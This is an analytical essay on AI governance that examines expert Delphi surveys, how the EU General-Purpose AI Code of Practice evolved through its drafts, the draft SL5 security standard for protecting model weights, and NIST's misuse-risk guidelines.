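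For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a "Policy Delphi", a version of the Delphi method that maps a range of views rather than seeking one answer. In mid-2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. Of these, 29 (14%) took part in at least one round, with 22 replies in the first and 19 in the second. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

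In the second round, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, and only 10% agreed. More respondents thought it important to give the EU AI Office and national authorities enough resources for enforcement (84%) than to develop standards with industry (55%). They were more divided on whether the EU should regulate chips and computing power, with 58% agreeing and 21% disagreeing. There were so few respondents that one person's answer changes a result by about five percentage points, and including more people from industry might well have changed the result on self-regulation.

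The study was also a loose form of Delphi. Ojanen and colleagues let new people join in the second round and did not give the panel detailed results from the first. This made sense because they wanted a wide range of views on a new set of policy options. But nobody reconsidered an earlier answer in light of the others' reasons, which is the step that seems to improve accuracy in the experiments.

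Saeri and colleagues ran the largest recent panel between September and November 2025. It had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds. But of the 826 invited people whose responses the team could track, only 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants volunteered, and may have been more worried about AI than the average expert.

The experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm from 24 AI risks over five years. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments added no new AI safeguards. It assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

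The count of 18 depends on both the pooling rule and the definitions. Saeri and colleagues report the panel's mean probabilities and say the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was. A few high estimates can pull a mean well above the median, so the count might be lower with medians. During a pilot, the team also raised the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. The next level down stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level. The team acknowledged the gap and described 10% as a reference point for comparison, not an objective threshold.

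### Why agreement on a measure is not enough

The 98% who support testing dangerous capabilities can still disagree about almost everything else in the requirement. Two of them could draw opposite conclusions from Amazon's biological trial if one compared the model with a search engine and the other looked at the quality of the plans.

The surveys also give some reason to think that agreement is weakest in the middle of a rating scale. Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, and 81% of "extremely vulnerable" ratings met the team's standard for consensus, compared with 14% of "moderately vulnerable" ratings. A pass mark usually lies between a trivial effect and an obviously dangerous one, so developers should expect more disagreement about it than about whether to run a test.

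A reported consensus may also hide how little the respondents committed to. Ojanen and colleagues added together neighbouring answers on a five-point scale and called the result high consensus if it passed 80%. The statement that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years met this threshold because 41% thought it unlikely and another 41% chose the neutral answer.

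Even genuine agreement on a measure would not show that it is adequate. Saeri and colleagues' panel expected "pragmatic" mitigations to reduce the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%, so these experts thought the mitigations would help a great deal but still leave a large risk. The survey described the mitigations only as pragmatic and cost-effective, so respondents may have had quite different policies in mind. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which policies would work, and they recommend a separate Delphi study on that question.

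Common thresholds also need different measures for different risks. Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm for biological and cyber misuse, but use the observed rate of AI progress for AI that automates AI research. A survey limited to whether developers should have "thresholds" would miss this difference.

A better panel would work through the four parts of one requirement. For the biological example, it would first settle who counts as a novice and what tools the comparison group may use. It would then ask each member what score difference would justify a particular safeguard, with a figure, a range and a reason. The organiser should publish both the average and the spread of the figures. If most answers fall between 8% and 12%, choosing 10% is fairly easy to defend. If they run from 2% to 40%, the experts have not agreed on a pass mark, even if they all support the test. The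 EU AI Office's threshold workshops would be a good place to try this.

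## How the EU Code of Practice changed from draft to draft

The surveyed experts widely agreed that developers should test their models, but agreed much less on what result should count as failure. The EU faced the same difficulty when it turned a few lines of law into instructions for AI companies. Its Code of Practice is unusually good evidence of how it handled this, because the drafters published three full drafts before the final text and explained many of their changes.

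### Why the AI Act left the detail to a code

The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55, which the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces, requires the companies that provide these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

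These duties lack most of the parts of a complete requirement. The cybersecurity duty specifies what to protect (the model and its physical infrastructure), but it includes no measure or test, and its only standard is that protection be "adequate".

In EU product safety law, legislators often set the goal and European standards bodies write the operational rules. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* places the AI Act in this tradition and explains that Article 56 provides for a code to spell out the duties of model providers. The drafters expected the Code to fill the gap until formal standards existed. They also wanted a text that could change faster than a law, because it had to cover models that nobody had built yet. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe contracts left incomplete for the same reason.

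Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. The Act binds companies whether they sign or not.

### How the drafting worked

On 30 July 2024, the EU AI Office invited people to help draft the code, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they included model providers, companies that build on the models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. They worked in four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical mitigation, and governance.

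The groups' chairs wrote the text. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interest in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical mitigation.

Participants could comment in writing or at three rounds of online group meetings. At the meetings on the first draft, they could speak, ask the chairs questions and answer theirs through polls. The chairs received 427 submissions in a consultation before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament.

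Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, which the Commission justified by calling providers the Code's "main addressees". The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the Commission promised to share minutes of these workshops with all participants.

| Version | Published | Written comments due | Time from that deadline to the next version |
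|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 3 weeks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 8 weeks |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Over 14 weeks |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, and the European Commission (2024) expected to present the final version at a closing meeting that month. The Code came out about ten weeks late, 23 days before the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect.

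The early rounds were very fast. The chairs had three weeks to read 354 submissions and produce the second draft, and they warned readers that an unchanged passage might be one they had not reached. Text that stayed the same between the first two drafts is therefore not necessarily a sign of agreement. One performance indicator, on how many copies of a model's weights have the required protection, appears twice in the second draft, the second time under a measure about publishing security details.

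### The list of systemic risks

The list of risks determines what a company has to look for. The Code also had to specify how to measure each risk and when it becomes too high.

| Version | Harm | Measure | Test | Pass mark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six named risks | Company's own indicators | "Best-in-class" evaluations | A level the company considers intolerable | Starting point |
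| Second draft | Five named risks | Company's own tiers | State-of-the-art evaluations | An unacceptable tier, on a common scale "where possible" | Firmer |
| Third draft | Four named risks | Numerical indicators, by best efforts | State-of-the-art evaluations, with at least one written scenario per risk | An unacceptable tier, with no common scale | Harm narrower, measure firmer, pass mark more discretionary |
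| Final text | The same four risks | Estimated likelihood and severity | Evaluations informed by risk modelling | Company's own acceptance criteria | Little change |

The six risks in the first draft were cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The chairs admitted they had not settled what makes a risk systemic and asked participants for criteria.

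The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) supplied some criteria for judging risks, including how fast the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a model provider could assess it. The number of listed risks fell from six to five, mostly because the chairs moved automated AI research under "loss of human oversight". They also narrowed some definitions. Cyber offence had covered any risk from finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, but the second draft limited it to abilities that could enable "large-scale sophisticated" attacks.

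The third draft made a larger cut by removing discrimination from the risks that every company had to assess. Companies still had to consider other risks, but had to select one only if they could reasonably foresee their model posing it and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The second condition is hard to meet for discrimination, because quite ordinary models can also discriminate.

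The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, criticised the chairs in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) for leaving harmful bias and threats to privacy out of the selected risks. It objected that the Act itself gives both as examples of systemic risk. Privacy had never been on the compulsory list, though; the first two drafts included it among the further risks that companies might consider.

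In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they introduced the new selection rule because stakeholders had asked for more clarity about the scope and process of identifying risks. That is a reason to write a clearer rule, but it doesn't explain why discrimination in particular should move.

The pass mark changed less visibly. The second draft asked companies to define their tiers, where possible, on a fixed scale so that they could be compared. The chairs deleted this from the third draft because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways. It did, but they could have limited that freedom instead. Without the fixed scale, two companies can both comply while setting different thresholds for biological weapons, much as OpenAI and Amazon do in their own policies.

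The chairs also illustrated what a tier might look like. In one example, a model becomes unacceptable once it can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The company would need a specified level of security before its model reached that point, but according to the example, such security "does not yet exist". The chairs said they were showing only the structure and did not endorse the content.

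The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), kept the four risks of CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Of the three requirements, this one settled earliest.

### Independent external assessment

Outside assessment is meant to catch dangers that a company's own staff miss or play down. The important questions are when a company must bring in an outside assessor, what the assessor examines, and what happens if the assessor objects.

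| Version | Harm | Measure | Test | Pass mark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Any systemic risk, especially a severe one | Capabilities, evidence or safeguards | "Sufficient" expert testing before release | None | Starting point |
| Second draft | Risks that are new, or that the company cannot assess alone | Relevant parts of the risk assessment | A qualified outsider, if the company can find one | None, and the company may disagree in writing | Qualifications firmer, duty more discretionary |
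| Third draft | Systemic risks, unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | Risk assessment, including model evaluations | An independent outsider before release | None | Duty firmer |
| Final text | Systemic risks, unless the model is "similarly safe" to another | Model evaluations | A qualified independent evaluator, if the company can appoint one | None | Duty about as firm, subject narrower |

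Under the first draft, companies would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing" before release, but the chairs did not define "sufficient". They asked participants who would count as an appropriate evaluator and when outside assessment might be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

Participants disagreed about whether outside assessment should be compulsory. The chairs reported that providers considered the market for assessors immature, feared a hidden system of government approval, and thought outside assessment could be onerous and unnecessary. Others insisted on mandatory testing before release. Everyone wanted to know who would count as a qualified assessor.

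In the second draft, the chairs required an outside assessor if the company could not provide enough evidence that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. They also required one if the company lacked the expertise or information to do the assessment, for example because the work needed secret national security information. Assessors had to know the subject, have experience of testing models where relevant, protect confidential material and be sufficiently independent.

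Suppose a company trains a model that is much better at virology than anything on the market. It can't show that the model adds no risk, so it looks for an outside assessor. If it searches in good faith and finds nobody qualified, it may rely on its own assessment and explain why in its report. If it finds an assessor who advises against release, it can release the model anyway, provided it takes the findings into account and records its disagreement. The company also decides, at least at first, whether its own evidence is enough to skip the search.

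The exceptions were there because requiring outside assessment would block every release if no qualified assessor existed. But if companies can easily excuse themselves, fewer assessors will have reason to enter the market. Therefore interface, a think tank, wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only when a company had searched for four weeks without finding anyone qualified. It argued that this would give new evaluation firms the certainty they needed.

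The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the safeguards in the third draft had been "considerably diluted" since the first, and criticised the narrower list of risks. But it welcomed the changes to outside assessment, which made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from it.

According to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final text keeps the default but exempts a company that can show either that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the Code, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The text gives a public call of 20 business days as an example of a proper search for an evaluator. That matches the four weeks interface proposed, though other participants may have wanted the same.

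The final duty covers model evaluations, whereas the third draft covered outside risk assessments more broadly. An outside evaluator might therefore test whether a model helps novices with virology without judging whether the company has set a reasonable threshold for "too much help."

The chairs said that few respondents had objected to the first draft's provisions on access after release, so they added detail, including legal protection for researchers acting in good faith. They suggested that assessors should get access within 30 days of a formal request and be free to publish 60 days after notifying the company. These deadlines were specific enough for an assessor to hold a company to them, but the chairs listed them only as possible performance indicators, which were later dropped.

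### Security of model weights

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned during training, so anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Of the Code's requirements, security came closest to having a single standard for all companies, but the final text again let companies choose their own.

| Version | Harm | Measure | Test | Pass mark | Change |
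|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Misuse of unreleased weights and related secrets | Not stated | Attack exercises and accredited reviews, as options | In proportion to the company's own risk tiers | Starting point |
| Second draft | The same | Which attackers the defences can stop | Outside reviews, attack exercises and rewards for finding flaws | RAND's Security Level 3 | Much firmer |
| Third draft | The same | The same | Security reviews and attack exercises | At least Security Level 3 or equivalent | About the same |
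| Final text | Theft of the model, or unauthorised access or release | Which attackers the defences can stop | Security reviews, attack exercises and similar checks | A goal the company sets, covering at least outside non-state attackers and insiders | Pass mark more discretionary |

In the first draft, the chairs asked which cybersecurity standards to apply and how these should differ from standards in other fields. Under the second draft, companies would have to stop "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, in line with the third of RAND's five security levels. The chairs encouraged companies that expected attacks by states to work towards level four or above.

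The drafters explained that people had asked for more concrete measures, and that they had chosen a level they believed was appropriate and expected feedback on it. This is a good use of a round, because a definite proposal gives security specialists something to criticize.

The second draft also listed practical steps. Companies would keep a register of every device that stored weights, encrypt the weights, limit who could reach them directly, and run background checks on staff with access. An auditor can check most of these steps, but a company could complete them all and still be vulnerable to a clever attacker. The RAND level was meant to address this by describing the attacker the defences had to stop.

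The third draft kept level three as a minimum. In the final text, each company instead defines its own "Security Goal". In setting the goal, the company must name the attackers it aims to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and take account of its models' current and expected capabilities. It must then apply a list of security measures or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The company is exempt if its model is less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

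A flexible goal can lead to stronger security. Level three may be too weak for a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and a company that takes the instruction about future capabilities seriously would aim higher. But the AI Office can no longer compare every company with the same minimum. A company that underestimates its model will also tend to set its goal too low, so one mistake can weaken both the risk assessment and the security.

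The pass mark became more discretionary between the March draft and the final text in July, the longest gap between versions. The final text lacks the boxes in which the chairs had explained earlier changes, so readers cannot tell from the text whether companies, governments or security specialists persuaded the chairs to make this one.

### The numbers that disappeared

The second draft contained many key performance indicators (KPIs), which made it look precise. For example, companies were to describe mitigations for 100% of their risk tiers, or state that none existed yet. They were also to repeat 50% of the evaluations relevant to lower tiers every six months, and to collect evidence after release in at least three ways for 75% of the risks at the highest tiers.

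Most of these KPIs measured whether a company had done the work rather than whether the model was safe. A company could describe a useless mitigation for every tier and score 100%. The chairs dropped all the KPIs from the third draft, told readers not to expect them in the final text, and said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. The Code probably lost less protection than the number of deleted KPIs suggests.

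They also replaced the fixed six-month cycle for repeating evaluations with new assessments triggered by certain events, to avoid unnecessary work. This could be better for safety if a company reacts promptly to a new capability, but a fixed schedule requires the company to repeat evaluations even when it sees no reason to.

The third draft lets a company reuse an earlier risk analysis, under certain conditions, when it derives a new model from one that has already passed, for instance by compressing it. One condition, among the clearest tests in the draft, is that the new model scores no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin, on every leading benchmark of general ability. If the old model scored 70 and 66 on two such benchmarks and the new one scores 69 and 71, the company has to do the analysis again because the second score rose. The chairs found it easier to define "no more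 capable than before" than "too dangerous", but the first definition is of little help with a new frontier model.

If early rounds of comments fix most of the errors in a text, later drafts should change less. The list of risks roughly follows that pattern, but the security requirements do not. The standard companies had to meet became much firmer in the second draft and looser at the end. Participants seem to have disagreed about how much discretion companies should have, and another round does not necessarily resolve that kind of disagreement.

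### The dispute over access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, said that model providers had structural advantages in the process. Industry writers replied that providers were a small share of the participants, would have to carry out the duties, and had knowledge the drafters needed.

The number of participants is a weak defence. If 1,000 people had split evenly into four groups, giving each of the 250 members of a group two minutes to speak would have taken over eight hours. A provider could attend the same meetings and also talk to the chairs in a much smaller workshop. The chairs were holding the fourth set of these workshops by late March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that they also planned extra workshops in the last round for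 civil society and for companies that build on the models. The chairs seem to have accepted that smaller meetings were useful to other groups too.

The stronger argument is that only a provider knows how long an evaluation takes on its systems or which staff can access the weights. But a provider also gains from a looser rule, so its advice has the bias that the economic models describe. The chairs therefore had reason to hear providers and check their claims, but they could check them only if people outside the workshops learned what the claims were. Detailed minutes help if they arrive before the next deadline.

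The chairs' explanations in the second draft are better evidence of who influenced the Code than unequal access or the timing of changes, because the chairs sometimes named the group that had raised an objection. A group with more access did not necessarily have more influence, and a change that followed a workshop may have had another cause.

| Objection to the first draft | Who raised it, according to the chairs | What the chairs did |
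|---|---|---|
| Sending a safety report to the AI Office could amount to asking for approval | Providers | Made the report due on release and no earlier |
| Outside assessment could be onerous and lead to approval by the back door | Providers | Limited the duty to two situations |
| Outside testing before release should be mandatory | Other stakeholders | Kept the duty in those two situations |
| There are no clear standards for estimating training compute | Providers | Referred to best practice and AI Office guidance |
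| A company should not have to send the AI Office the same report it uses internally | "Some respondents" | Removed the duty |
| Security measures are too vague | Not stated | Specified RAND's Security Level 3 |

Providers clearly got some of what they asked for. The fifth objection was partly about cost, but respondents also warned that if companies had to send the regulator their internal reports unchanged, company lawyers might insist on approving research into risks before staff could begin it. That could happen, but without this requirement a company can give the regulator a more reassuring account than the one its managers read.

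Other changes made the Code more demanding, including the change to the security level and, later, the stronger default on outside assessment. So the drafts did not move steadily in the providers' favour. They also cannot show whether the workshops led to the changes, because providers could have made the same points in the written survey.

Trade secrets complicated both the consultation and the text. Companies may be unwilling to describe their security or unreleased models in front of 1,000 people. The workshops gave them only limited protection because rival providers attended and the minutes were to go to everyone. Competitive dialogue protects secrets better because its meetings are private.

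The chairs tried to separate what the AI Office sees, under a legal duty of confidentiality, from what the public sees. Under the second draft, a company could remove sensitive commercial information from the public version of its safety report if the commercial harm of publishing it would be disproportionate to the benefit for society. It could also withhold security details that would help an attacker. The company would still be the first to judge what to remove, and someone who reads only the public version would have little chance of challenging that judgement.

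Outside assessors were a harder problem because they need access to the model itself. The second draft called for "non-restrictive" access after release, subject to agreed rules. Industry critics said this went far beyond existing practice, in which companies gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality terms.

The dispute also led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She can examine whether the Commission treated people fairly and handled conflicts of interest properly, but her recommendations are not binding, and it is not her job to decide whether level three was the right standard for model weights. Even a successful complaint would therefore not show whether better access for other groups would have produced a safer text.

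A private developer has no duty to consult 1,000 people, but it could easily copy the boxes in which the chairs explained their changes. For each revision, the developer would state what changed, what kind of respondent asked for the change and why it agreed. The chairs did this in three weeks. The developer would not have to name anyone, and outsiders would have some way to see whose advice it was taking.

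### Who signed, and how the text applies

The chairs describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the final text. The European Commission (2025) told providers of the most advanced models that they could rely on the Safety and Security chapter to meet their obligations. A company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way.

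Most of the leading Western developers signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, leaving out the parts on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal to sign shows a limit of this kind of consultation. The chairs had to write a code strict enough to give meaning to Article 55 but acceptable enough for companies to sign. This gives any large company some bargaining power, even if it never attends a workshop. A private developer writing its own policy doesn't need anyone's signature, so it can adopt a requirement its competitors dislike, though it may then bear costs they avoid.

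The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but under its original timetable the Commission could not fine model providers until a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. During the first year, companies were applying the Code without the threat of a fine, so their willingness to sign is weak evidence of how they will behave when the AI Office challenges one of their thresholds.

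The AI Office can encourage revisions to the Code as the technology changes, but the chairs noted in the third draft that companies would need to sign any update. A stricter version could therefore lose signatories, which may discourage the AI Office from proposing one.

The AI Office could also make the requirements firmer by using its own standard to judge the tiers that companies have written. The contractors it has hired to develop risk thresholds could supply that standard. The AI Office could then question a company's pass mark without reopening the Code, but it would have to defend its own standard against a company that knows the model better.

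## Draft security standards and guidance in the United States

The EU's final Code lets each company choose which attackers its security should stop. In the United States, a group of security specialists has tried to specify what a developer would need to withstand the most capable states in the world. Version 0.1 of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is dated March 2026, and compliance is voluntary. NIST, the US standards agency, has also been drafting voluntary guidance, but it consults outsiders very differently.

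### From RAND's levels to a draft standard

"SL5" means Security Level 5, the top of the scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, listed ways to steal a model's weights, and estimated which groups could carry out each one. The list has 38 entries, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

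RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six who worked on information security for the government. In a process resembling a loose Delphi panel, experts estimated how feasible each attack was, commented on RAND's tentative scores in later rounds, and then met in workshops. RAND published a rough average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. This saves experts time, but those who didn't comment on a score may have agreed with it or may have known nothing about it.

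RAND described what each level would take but did not say any company had to reach one. It called a later extension of the scale, which covers the research insights behind AI models, "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, set out to turn level 5 into requirements.

In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) described the task force as around 40 people whom she and a colleague were "quietly running". *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes about 50 participants in two tracks. Decision-makers from AI companies, government, chip suppliers and data-centre operators identified obstacles, while engineers and security researchers worked on the technical questions in specialised groups. By March 2026 the technical track alone had about 100 people. The task force wanted American AI companies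 to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart's talk describes some of what AI companies needed from the standard. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and government clearances take too long, so the draft has companies vet their own staff under a private scheme with five levels of sensitivity. Engineers would refuse to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, so the draft allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the secure network. Splitting information into strict compartments would slow research too much, so researchers can try out code fairly freely on most of that network, though not inside the "weight enclaves", the isolated areas that hold the protected models.

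The match suggests that the companies' working conditions shaped the text, but it does not show that the result is secure enough. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may be inadequate against a state and ask for evidence on the question.

The talk also discussed whether anyone could still use a model at level 5. Under the draft, staff could use it inside the company, but customers could not reach it over the internet because the draft bars outside connections to the secure network. SecurityWeek reported that RAND had concluded it was not currently feasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. The drafters therefore wrote mainly for a company whose models are close to automating AI research, because much of the value of such models would come from internal use.

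### Filling in the blanks in NIST's catalogue

NIST's *Special Publication 800-53* is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls used by US government agencies and many companies. Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, one control calls for entrances with two sets of interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from slipping in behind an employee, but leaves their locations blank. An overlay is a document that fills in such blanks for a particular use and adds guidance. The SL5 draft specifies these doors at every entrance to and exit from a secure area.

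Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because the catalogue is well tested, many organisations already follow it, and readers can easily see what is new. But the catalogue has gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* criticises existing standards for not defining model weights or training runs as critical data and so leaving operators to improvise. The catalogue also has no direct equivalent for some of the building work involved, so the drafters adapted the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret material.

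This first version covers 43 controls, chosen because they take years to prepare. For ten of them, the added guidance is mostly to apply a separate NIST publication on supply chains. The draft also leaves some details unspecified. For example, companies must test whether someone could smuggle information out, but each decides how often, so one could test every month and another every three years, and both would comply.

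### Two encryptors and a missing chip

The table compares a control that an auditor could check today with one that depends on hardware that companies cannot yet buy.

| Control | Harm | Measure | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links between sites | Someone intercepts the traffic | Number, makers and validation level of the encryptors | Inspection of devices and certificates | At least two makers, with every device at Level 3 or above |
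| Isolation of AI chips | An intruder who controls the host computer reads the model from the chip | Whether the host can reach protected memory | Company checks a sample of chips before accepting them | No access, but sample size and attack methods not stated |

A company that links two secure sites must pass the traffic through at least two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers. Each encryptor's cryptographic module must be certified at Level 3 or above under FIPS 140-3, a US federal standard. Two manufacturers are better than one because identical devices have identical flaws. If there were a 10% chance that an attacker knew a way through any given manufacturer's product, two devices from the same manufacturer would still leave a 10% chance of a breach, while devices from two manufacturers would leave 1%, as long as their flaws were unrelated.

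The test is established, but the required level may be too low. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether Level 3 protects well enough against a state, or whether companies need encryptors certified by the National Security Agency, which are available to government bodies and their contractors. They also ask whether any long-distance link can be made safe enough, even with several encryptors. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company meets the requirement without knowing whether its traffic is safe.

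The requirement for AI chips is harder to test. These chips get their programs and data from an ordinary host computer. The draft requires the chip itself to decide which parts of its memory the host may read, so that an intruder who takes over the host cannot copy the weights. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor for some of this protection, and chip makers do not design their commercial products to withstand physical attack.

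Researchers have published a design that does not trust the host's processor. Alternatively, a company could let its chips run only bundles of operations that reviewers have checked for leaks. This approach needs no help from the chip maker but may complicate the work. An assessor would test the two solutions differently, which is a good reason not to specify the test in detail yet. The drafters leave open whether suitable chips will be available in time.

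Under the draft, a company's own security chief or site security manager also certifies its secure areas. The drafters ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A separate RAND report on compliance describes several alternatives, including government-enforced standards and an industry consortium that certifies companies. Either would give someone outside the company a reason to check its claims.

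### Writing requirements years ahead

Leaving a detail open until the buyer knows more, which is often a good choice in the economic models, works less well for chips and buildings. A chip maker has to include security features before it sends the design for manufacture, so a company that asks for them once the chips are on sale is too late for that generation. Builders need to plan electromagnetic shielding before the walls go up. SecurityWeek reported RAND's view that the necessary measures could take five years. Five years from 2024 is 2029, the end of the task force's target period.

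Drafting early makes mistakes more likely, and the SL5 draft gives no cost estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that shielding costs 10 if built during construction and 40 if added later. A company that is sure the specification is right should build the shielding now if the chance of needing it is above 25%. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the specification is wrong and the early work is useless, the chance of needing it has to exceed about 33%. A company that is unsure of the specification therefore has reason to build less in advance, but should still build what it is likely enough to need. This also assumes that the company can add shielding in time. If it cannot, waiting might mean running a dangerous model without adequate protection.

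Some mistakes would cost much more than others. The draft requires shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, and the drafters ask whether less would do. If so, companies that bought racks early will have wasted some money. A mistake about training across several sites could be far more expensive. The draft keeps each weight enclave in a single facility and bans direct network links between enclaves. Large transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it impractical to train one model at several sites. A company that follows the rule may concentrate everything at one site unnecessarily if the drafters are wrong about the danger of such links, but if they are right, a company that ignores it may end up with several expensive sites that cannot train a model together at level 5.

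A company can often install security hardware before deciding how to set it. For example, the draft calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave but does not give the speed. Copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days at one megabit per second and less than three weeks at ten. The slower limit is safer, but researchers also need to get their results out, and nobody will know how much capacity they need until they have worked this way for a while.

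Prototypes could expose some mistakes before companies build at full scale. Thiergart's team is building mock level 5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme. Working in one for a few months would provide better evidence about the speed limit than another workshop.

### NIST's two drafts on misuse

NIST publishes a complete draft, lets anyone comment on it, and then publishes a revision. It did this for *AI 800-1*, its voluntary guidelines on preventing people from misusing powerful general-purpose models. The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came out in July. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft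 followed in January 2025.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Seven, from anticipating misuse to being open about it | The same seven subjects, reworded |
| Which risk counts | Misuse, with a comparison to other tools in the impact assessment | The additional risk that the model introduces |
| Organisations other than developers | Mentioned, but outside the focus | Suggestions for eight groups, including cloud companies and app stores |
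| Measurement | A list of difficulties | The difficulties and a new appendix on methods |
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Examples in the text | A separate appendix for cyber and another for chemical and biological misuse |

NIST mostly added detail to its first draft. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse is about sixteen pages, almost as long as the first draft's main text. The added detail should help a developer that knows it has to test for biological risk but does not know how.

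The emphasis on additional risk, which NIST calls "marginal risk", has a more mixed effect. Asking what a model adds to existing tools is reasonable, but in the first draft those tools could include other AI models, which would raise the baseline with every release. If each of five successive models raises novices' scores by 4 points over the previous one, and the limit is 10 points, every model passes, even though the fifth raises scores 20 points above where they started. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's would avoid this.

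In its first draft, NIST told developers to decide for themselves what level of risk was unacceptable for each threat, to weigh risks against benefits, and to adjust the level if, for example, they came to expect larger benefits. The second draft still let them meet the objectives in whatever way they considered appropriate and proportionate.

Several commenters published their submissions, so readers can compare their requests with the second draft. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* asked for objectives that followed the life of a model from before training to after an incident. NIST kept its objectives in the same order, but the second draft has a diagram that places them in the AI lifecycle. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report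 misuse after release. The second draft suggests that users report misuse to the police, incident databases and the companies involved.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". NIST did adapt the guidelines to suit developers of open models. But others may have asked for the same thing, and NIST announced its main changes without saying which comments had led to them.

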